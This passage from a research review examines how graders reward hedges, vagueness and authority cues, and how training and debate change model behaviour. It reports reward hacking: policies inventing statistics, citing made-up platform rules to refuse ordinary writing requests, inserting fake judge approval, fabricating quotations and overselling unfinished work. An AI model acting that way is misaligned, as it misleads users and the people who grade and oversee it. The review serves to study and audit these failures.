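Four of the five judges accepted answers less often when they were hedged, whether the answers were right or wrong. An auditor who tested only wrong answers would see fewer false positives and conclude that hedges make judges more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers in this set. Most judges also accepted right answers less often when they contained confident phrases, though the drop was usually much smaller than with hedges.

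Some of the inserted hedges may have deserved the penalty. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could read as declining to answer. However, nine human judges with the same reference answers were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%). This doesn't contradict the finding that people rely less on hedged answers they can't check, because these judges could check each answer against a key.

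Given a right and a wrong answer, GPT-4o chose the right one 93% of the time when neither was hedged and 88% of the time when only the right one was. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 47%. When Llama 3 70B was the judge in a comparison of two models, it chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5's 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges. A developer using that judge to choose between models could pick the worse one because it hedges less.

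All five judges are now old. The larger ones were generally less sensitive to hedges, so current judges may do better, but GPT-4o's results show that size alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Open doubt loses, but vague prose can win

These results count against the simple claim that training rewards hedging. Most of the reward models and judges tested would push a policy to drop its hedges on factual questions, including justified ones. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy to test this.

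A grader's response to a blunt disclaimer before a quiz answer is poor evidence of how it would treat balanced prose. A quiz question has one right answer, so a writer who says "I'm not entirely sure" admits that they may not have it. Someone who asks whether a country should screen everyone for a disease wants the considerations on each side, and a reply that gives them can sound cautious without admitting ignorance. A grader could easily penalise the disclaimer and reward the balanced reply. Testing this would require pairs of long answers with the same arguments and conclusion, with the balancing phrases removed from one answer in each pair.

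Bharadwaj and colleagues test vagueness and jargon, which are closer to this kind of writing. They define a vague answer as one that makes many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The jargon version of another answer replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis".

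One study tested four earlier-generation Skywork reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on 100 pairs of answers for each feature, including jargon and vagueness. Three people also judged every pair, because these two features have no correct ranking and an auditor needs to know what readers prefer. The reward models chose vague and jargon-heavy answers much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for each of these features. The AI judges also chose vague answers more often than people did.

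The questions used to test vagueness were mostly about language-processing research, where readers need specifics, so the preference for vague answers is hard to defend. But vague answers, as defined here, also cover more ground, so the graders may have been rewarding breadth.

If the result holds more widely, a policy that is unsure of its answer can score better by being vague than by hedging. "Several factors affect how a positive result should be interpreted" is almost impossible to get wrong, and it avoids the penalty for doubt that "I'm not sure, but I think it's 9%" would receive. An auditor who counts only hedges would miss the shift to vagueness, and might even welcome the drop in hedging.

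The training data contained only a slight preference for jargon. When just one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models' stronger preference may therefore exaggerate a weak pattern in human choices, or something that tends to accompany jargon in good answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases toward vagueness and jargon by retraining. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. Disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, with almost no change in general accuracy. For flattery, the same retraining raised disagreement from 41% to 44%, because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and retraining widened the gap. It's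 therefore worth measuring what people prefer before deciding to correct a bias.

Evidence on tone is more limited. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword about 1,600 pairs from hh-rlhf while keeping their meaning, then scored them with an older OpenAssistant reward model. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after. Among the features they tracked, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect. When a rejected answer became more positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 12%, which is a small effect. A calm answer can be quite negative, so an auditor who wants to test the effect of calmness still needs pairs that contrast calm wording with agitated wording.

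### Expert labels and citations

An auditor can test whether credentials sway a judge by keeping the answers fixed and changing only their stated source. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o this way on 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The prompt attributed one answer to "a human expert in the field" and the other to an unknown source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and 44% when the second answer had it. The label "human author" produced a smaller gap, 54% against 47%.

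The 18-point gap for experts is probably real. The 7-point gap could be chance, because these are net figures and don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. Marioriyad and colleagues tested the expert label only with GPT-4o and on these questions. Their other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as unknown, by 3 points on the same questions. Labels that dated answers to 2025 or 1950 affected GPT-4o more than the expert label did, so tests of citations should keep the publication year constant.

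The judges had to give a reason for each choice, and they cited clarity, completeness and other qualities of the text but never mentioned a label. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to look for this bias, and swapping the labels is better.

These labels came from the evaluation prompt, which a judge has some reason to trust. During training, a policy can only make such claims inside its own answer, such as "As a physician, I'd say 90%". An auditor should test claims placed there too, since a judge may give them less weight.

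Authority can also affect a panel of judges. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges discuss which of two texts was better. One played an ordinary member of the public, and the other played a role such as "Expert" or "Judge". The ordinary judge tended to move towards the authority's first verdict, mostly within four turns. But two ordinary judges also converged when they talked, so discussion itself explains part of the shift. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority had influence mainly because the authoritative judge held its position while the other gave way. When an authority played by GPT-4o rated the texts as equal, the other judge didn't follow.

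Two larger studies tested what models accept as true rather than how they grade. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in maths, law and medicine, followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." The endorser held one of four ranks. On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 54% with no endorsement. A wrong endorsement lowered that by 2 points when it came from a first-year medical student, 3 from a third-year student, 9 from a chief resident and 36 from a board-certified physician. Many other models showed the same trend, though less neatly.

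Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. However, they took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. An AI judge that reasons before grading might be less susceptible.

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, paired true and false claims with real and invented citations and checked seven models' responses for errors. Invented citations raised error rates most when the claim was true, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they lowered the error rate in three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, raised it in three, and barely changed it in the seventh. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

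Some of these models seem to become suspicious of a claim because its citation looks wrong. This differs from deference to sources, which would make a model do better on true claims and worse on false ones. If AI judges behave the same way, a fake citation could lead them to reject a correct answer. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the mere presence of a source can distract a model.

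Neither study had a model score an answer, so neither shows whether citations raise the reward. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work that added fake references to answers being compared. An auditor should repeat that test on the judge in use, and also test relevant citations. If fake and relevant citations raise the score by the same amount, the judge isn't checking them.

The table shows whether each effect raises or lowers an answer's score. A dash means that the experiments described here don't establish the direction. None of those experiments varied concessions alone.

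| Cue | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on a right answer | Lower | Lower for most; slightly higher for GPT-4 Turbo in one test |
| Hedge on a wrong answer | Lower, except AllenAI's model on trivia | Lower for most; slightly higher for GPT-4 Turbo in one test |
| Confident phrase | — | Slightly lower for most |
| Positive tone | Slightly higher in one older model | — |
| Calm tone | — | — |
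| Concession | — | — |
| Expert label | — | Higher for GPT-4o |
| Citation | — | — (mixed effects on belief) |
| Jargon | Higher than people would give | — |
| Vagueness | Higher than people would give | Higher than people would give |
| Extra length, school maths | Higher in one older model, lower in four newer ones | — |

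## Comparing a model before and after training

A grader can favour a cue that the model never learns, so an auditor has to compare the model with an earlier copy to find out what training changed.

The comparison uses two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, one from before the training and one from after. Both answer the same questions several times under the same system prompt. The auditor counts the cues in each answer and checks the answer against a key. Raters then approve or reject the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. No rater should see the same question twice, because judging the first answer would help them judge the second.

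Approval on its own can't show whether a model improved. In this invented example, models A and B start from the same checkpoint and each give 200 answers:

| | Before training | Model A, after | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Right answers approved | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong answers approved | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Approval | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |

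Both models gain ten points of approval. Model B gains them by getting more answers right. Model A makes as many mistakes as before, but raters miss more of them.

The false positive rate can also rise without the model becoming more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes before training, half of them obvious, and raters approve 20% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. If training fixes every obvious mistake and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%. The auditor should therefore compare false positives only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong.

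If cues and false positives rise together, the auditor still has to show that the cues caused the false positives. A direct test is to edit the cues out of the later checkpoint's wrong answers and have new raters judge the edited answers. If the false positive rate drops back, the cues were responsible. If it stays high, the answers have become more convincing in some other way, such as by contradicting themselves less.

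### More approval, no more right answers

Wen and colleagues ran the first test of this kind with human raters. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as right only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

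The policies were small, with seven billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest official tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

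For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
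| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters of the trained model did worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong. The comparison is unusually clean on the reading task because each question had only two choices. Both checkpoints must have picked the same wrong answer, so only their arguments differed.

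Raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the model's programs after training than before (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Before training, the model might begin a wrong argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One answer about academic publishing included made-up statistics, and a rater wrote that they showed the answer was correct. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8%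 of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as wrong.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing than that it does so by making them sound calm and balanced. They did not measure hedges, concessions or tone. The invented statistics and quotations are the closest thing in their results to a sober style.

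They also tried to detect the misleading answers from inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. An earlier probe had almost perfectly picked out the flawed programs of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. An improved version of that probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. This isn't very surprising, because the sleeper agent had been trained to switch between good and bad code, and a probe can find that switch. A model that writes a wrong program because it can't solve the problem may have no such switch.

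### A reading test without the reading

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. Three researchers who wanted to build on it went through the published code and found that training had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward models were given none of the story and scored the argument using only the question and the two choices.

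The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. Training could improve little except the argument. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The released pre-RLHF checkpoint had already chosen B on 88.5% of questions.

The critics then ran a corrected version with the Chatbot Arena setup. They gave the full story to both the policy and the grader, used a newer model that could take in longer texts, and had it argue before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward and ended at about 72%, compared with about 50% in the original. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text matters a great deal, but the older model or the order of answer and argument must also have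 contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

The original team replied that common training software shortens texts in this way, and that companies with less computing power may well do the same. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They still described the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree. The critics objected that the paper mentions neither the shortening nor the withheld story, and presents its setup as ordinary practice.

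The reply is more convincing about the grader than about the policy. Many real raters can't read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will inherit that weakness. Hiding most of the story from the policy is harder to defend, because it leaves the policy no way to be right. But the corrected run goes far in the other direction by using a grader that reads everything. Neither team tested a policy that has the whole text with a grader that only skims it, which is probably the setup closest to ordinary practice.

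The critics did not repeat the human study, so its central measurement stands. Raters who had the passage approved more wrong answers when the trained model argued for them. This shows what a policy can learn when it can't find the answer and its grader can't check, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The criticism affects the programming result less. The length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions in that experiment, and the critics did not retrain that model. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, and these got more answers right and fooled raters far less often with their mistakes. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

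### Fewer admissions of ignorance, more vague wording

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did count some cues before and after training. They compared two Llama models with versions that RLHF had optimised for users' immediate satisfaction. In their main test, an assistant helps a customer in a virtual shop. The customer can see only prices, while the assistant may also know whether a product has the feature the customer wants. For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

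| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature | Said it was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

During training, honest admissions of ignorance almost disappeared, but weasel words, such as "many experts say" and "it could be argued", became 26.8% more frequent in the shop. Their frequency also rose by just under 10% on a set of political questions and on a broader set of advice questions. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

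Reward models that penalise open doubt but overvalue vague prose would push a policy to express less doubt and write more vaguely. An auditor who counted only one of these cues would miss the shift from one to the other.

Training seems to have changed the claims more than the information behind them. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal belief from the probability it gave to "true" in a multiple-choice version of the question. Their "Bullshit Index" is

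BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model actually claimed the statement was true. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the belief perfectly (or reverse it perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that the two are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. A correction that teaches such a model more facts would probably miss the problem.

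The phrase counts are less reliable than the table because an AI judge did the counting, and people who labelled the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. However, the judge matched the majority label fairly well, and did so every time at least 80% of the people agreed.

The vague phrases also seem unlikely to have caused the damage. Before training, customers made slightly worse purchases when answers contained weasel words, but after training this link disappeared. Paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead, had the worst effect. An example is praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. The estimated harm to the customer from paltering nearly doubled after training. A word list can't catch paltering, because the answer misleads through what it omits.

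### Official refusals that impressed AI judges

A before-and-after test scored by an AI judge can fail when that judge has the same weakness as the one used for training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three policies against these smaller judges.

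Training with judges that didn't reason led to the usual reward hacking, with the training judge's scores approaching 9 while the large judge's scores eventually fell. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, which on a chart looks like a policy that has learned its task.

The researchers then read 100 answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for a short essay about habits worth changing, the policy declined, claiming that platform rules forbade the request. It quoted a rule invented to fit the request, then added an assessment that praised the refusal as correct and clear. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 answers.

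GPT-4.1 also rated these answers highly when it compared them with an older Gemini model's answers on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The Llama policy, a small model whose strategy was built on refusing to write, scored 89.6%, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's "hard prompts". A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those prompts, partly by adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. The two Qwen policies trained with the scoring judges did not reach the same level, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

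These refusals sound like they come from a careful institution, with a cited rule and a calm explanation. But the model also formatted its answers so that a judge could mistake the self-assessment in them for the grading itself. Liu and colleagues did not test the two features separately, so the official tone may have contributed a lot to the scores or almost nothing. Rescoring the refusals without the self-assessment would help to settle this.

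The small reasoning judges had learned from the large judge's written reasoning, and had apparently copied its blind spots along with its standards. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the resulting policies no longer scored well with the large judge. The trick still fooled the large judge when its instructions warned about it. Reading a hundred answers revealed the problem, which neither a rising score from a second AI judge nor a good benchmark result had shown.

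Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes something milder in everyday use. The post, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, draws mainly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In Greenblatt's experience, AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. A model would leave out the trickier parts of a large project and then report success with a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks. Some of these reports convinced the other AI systems Greenblatt had asked to review the work.

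This is one practitioner's account, without a controlled comparison between checkpoints. Greenblatt notes that the tasks were unusually difficult and the models often ran unsupervised for a long time, which would make such failures more common. Both models have since been superseded. In the post, the model typically answered no at once when asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions. An auditor can use this as a test by asking both checkpoints the same question after each task. If training widens the gap between the model's report on its work and its answer to that question, the model is overselling work that it can recognise as unfinished.

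### Does training make models calmer?

RLHF usually makes a model's output more neutral, though not on every task. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and used a classifier to score the sentiment of each summary. The variance of these scores, which measures how far the summaries spread between very negative and very positive, was 0.210 after fine-tuning on examples. After RLHF it was 0.184, 0.121 or 0.073, depending on the strength of the drift penalty. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF ones more neutral.

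Krasitskii and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They blame the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the summaries became flatter as the penalty grew stronger. But the starting model wrote the most emotional summaries, so a stronger penalty should preserve emotion. They also attribute about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty, but in their table, 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect on those words that was negative. The equivalent figure for the reward model is 58%, and neither is a share of the total suppression. The flattening may well be real, but this evidence is no reason to weaken the penalty.

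Fiction shows a similar shift. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, and classified the main emotion in each sentence.

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
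| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training took the model's narration from less neutral than the human authors' to more neutral, leaving it no closer to theirs. The model lost the more agitated emotions, while sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models moved in the same direction. Li and colleagues can't say whether graders caused this, since task-oriented examples could have had the same effect. Part of the change at the first stage may also come from prompting, because the untrained model received only the story, while the trained versions were also told to continue it.

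Post-training seems to make Gemma's fiction calmer but its responses to failure more agitated, though the experiments behind these two findings used models of different sizes. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles, many of them unsolvable, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of conversations with the largest Gemma model contained strong expressions of distress, such as "I give up". To compare checkpoints, the researchers had each model continue the same half-written answers. From a neutral opening, Gemma became highly distressed in 2% of continuations before post-training and 6% after. The figure was zero for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models. An audit of tone should include difficult conversations as well as single questions.

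A calm answer also doesn't show that the process behind it was calm. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as "desperate" and "calm", but doesn't claim that the model feels anything. Compared with the base model, the post-trained model had stronger "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" patterns just before its replies, and weaker "enthusiastic", "playful" and "spiteful" ones. The shift was much the same on neutral and upsetting prompts, which suggests a general change of register.

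The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Moving from strong suppression of "desperate" to strong amplification raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one amplified run, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text. Amplifying "calm" cut cheating to about 10%, but on other prompts it made the model more sycophantic. An auditor therefore can't always add or remove a tone without affecting substance.

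### How much of the manner did developers ask for?

These comparisons are all hard to interpret, mainly because developers teach some of the manner on purpose. Their published guidelines for models ask for balance and calibrated language, so training a model to follow those guidelines should produce more hedges and concessions even if no grader overvalues them.

Teaching a model a particular tone can be easy. Soligo and colleagues collected 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. Strong distress fell from 35% of responses to 0.3%, including on questions unrelated to numbers, while scores in maths, science and reasoning held steady. Anthropic also suggests that strengthening representations of calm could make models less likely to write code that cheats. An auditor who later found unusual calm in a model trained to be calm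 would be measuring the intended effect of that training.

Checking the model after each stage of training only partly shows why it hedges. If hedges increase during fine-tuning on examples, before any grader has scored an answer, the model is probably imitating the examples. But guidelines can also influence the model through the grader, as in Constitutional AI, where a judge follows written principles. An increase once grading begins could therefore come from the principles or from the judge's bias.

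It is more informative to look at where the new hedges appear. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong, both before and after training, while its hedged answers increase from 15 to 35. These numbers are invented:

| | Hedged and wrong | Hedged and right | Yule's Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| After, outcome 1 | 30 | 5 | 0.57 |
| After, outcome 2 | 18 | 17 | 0.02 |

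In outcome 1, the model adds hedges only to wrong answers, which is the goal of guidelines that ask for calibrated language. In outcome 2, the model hedges more, but readers learn almost nothing from its hedges. A similar check works for concessions. A request for balance should produce more concessions on contested questions, such as whether to screen a whole population for a disease, and none on the arithmetic of a single test result.

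A developer can also train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint with the same graders, leaving the examples and principles about tone out of one copy. If the manner still increases in that copy, something else must be causing it, and the graders would be the first place to look. Outside auditors can rarely do this, but they can still distinguish the two outcomes in the table. The second outcome is a fault even if the developer asked for more hedging, because under the guidelines, hedges should match the model's reliability, and training produced only the wording.

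## Testing whether debate rewards truth or presentation

In most of the experiments so far, the grader heard only one side. Raters believed invented statistics, and an AI judge accepted invented platform rules, when nobody had a reason to expose them. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose false claims.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei expect debate to favour honest debaters, because a liar has to defend every step of a false argument, while the opponent only has to refute one.

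But the liar also gets to reply. On the disease question, a debater for 90% could calmly respond to the correct calculation by saying it overlooks how clinicians interpret results in practice. This is vague and irrelevant, but a judge who can't see that has little to go on except the debaters' manner, so the better performer may win whichever side is right. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. If that answer is often wrong, training better debaters will lead judges to wrong answers more often.

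Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on graders' judgements, where nobody argues back. If judges choose the right answer more often with debate, the opponent is probably helping them.

### When a persuasive manner cancels out

Under the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, a debater can cancel the advantage an opponent gains from presentation by adopting the same manner. Suppose that being right adds 0.4 to a debater's score with the judge, so that the true side wins 60% of debates. If only the debater on the wrong side adopts a manner that also adds 0.4, each side wins half the time. If both debaters adopt it, the true side wins 60% again. Consultancy has no opponent to offset the effect of presentation, so a biased judge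 does more damage there.

This assumes that both debaters can exploit the bias equally, and often they can't. One may have the last word, or play a critic whose only job is to attack. A forceful style may also distract the judge from the arguments, which would reduce the 0.4. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a style helps one role more than another.

### Early experiments with fixed sides

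Early experiments often simulated a weak judge by hiding information from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had AI models argue over questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. More persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers, and human judges did better than AI ones. Debaters in this setting help partly by supplying passages that the judge lacks, which is different from helping a judge who has all the evidence but can't evaluate it.

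*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat judges who answered without help.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a likely reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An auditor can check this before any training by asking the critic and the judge each for verdicts on the same few hundred answers. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and recommends checking whether the judge verifies a critique or accepts it without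 verification.

None of these experiments trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained them on the hidden-story task, and judges became more accurate. But the researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on debates makes a model choose right answers more often.

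### Training with and without an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, never saw the correct answers and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one for most of the training.

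In the single-player runs, the policy (named Alice in the prompts) wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate runs, the same policy also played a critic named Bob, who read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. Bob's reward was 1 minus Alice's, and training improved the policy in both roles. Another run replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer.

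Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without an opponent, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with checked answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one. The two-point gain is modest and rests on three single-player runs and four debate runs. The researchers also acknowledge treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates their certainty.

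After accuracy peaked in the single-player runs, it fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop there, which makes a method that holds its accuracy more useful than one that reaches a peak only briefly.

To track how reliable the judge was, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

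MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 wrong ones, the MCC is 0.73. If the judge later accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.34, even though the policy's reward (the share of its answers accepted) has risen from 75% to 94% and the judge is still right 79% of the time.

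In the single-player runs the judge's MCC fell steadily. With debate it held up for much longer.

In debate, the policy might have exploited the judge later simply because it was learning more slowly. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both players had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through, and accuracy still didn't collapse. A single-player run at the lower learning rate would settle whether slower learning explains the difference.

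### What the players learned to write

Without an opponent, the policy learned to insert comments into its solutions approving of its own reasoning, written as if by the judge or by Bob, the absent opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

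In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing any letters left. The policy answered 128 by counting which of the first seven letters might remain and assuming that letter 9 came next. But letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it already, so the correct answer is 704. The solution also included the claims "Bob can't find flaws" and "Confident. I'm right." The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language.

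The impersonation didn't appear with debate. The judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step, and some exchanges went as Irving and colleagues hoped. In one, Alice's minimum was at a value that the variables could never take, and Bob pointed this out within a 100-word limit. The judge never found the true minimum, but it could check Bob's objection and ruled against Alice. In another exchange, Alice's solution was right, and Bob falsely accused it of contradicting itself. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the accusation.

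Bob wasn't honest, though. The usual prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often conceded. Late in training Bob rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. Instead, Bob either pointed to steps that Alice really had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem.

Bob behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than fifty words. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and stressed these claims with bold type and capitals. The judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debates with the normal judge. But Alice also started using bold type, capitals and accusations in these replies.

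The players learned to argue emphatically. Bob conceded less often as training went on, and Alice's replies became more agitated, so two of the four sober cues weakened. The closest thing to a sober cue was authoritative language, which was a feature of the runs without an opponent. An auditor who looked only for hedges and balance would have found little wrong with these transcripts. However, Kenton and colleagues described the style from a partly automated reading and didn't test whether it won votes. Bob's invented quotations may have won the votes on their own, and the capitals may have had no effect.

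The balance between the players also depended on word limits. In early runs without them, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will exploit the judge unless something restrains the players. Limiting the critique to between 50 and 150 words was enough here, although at 150 Bob was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. The drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

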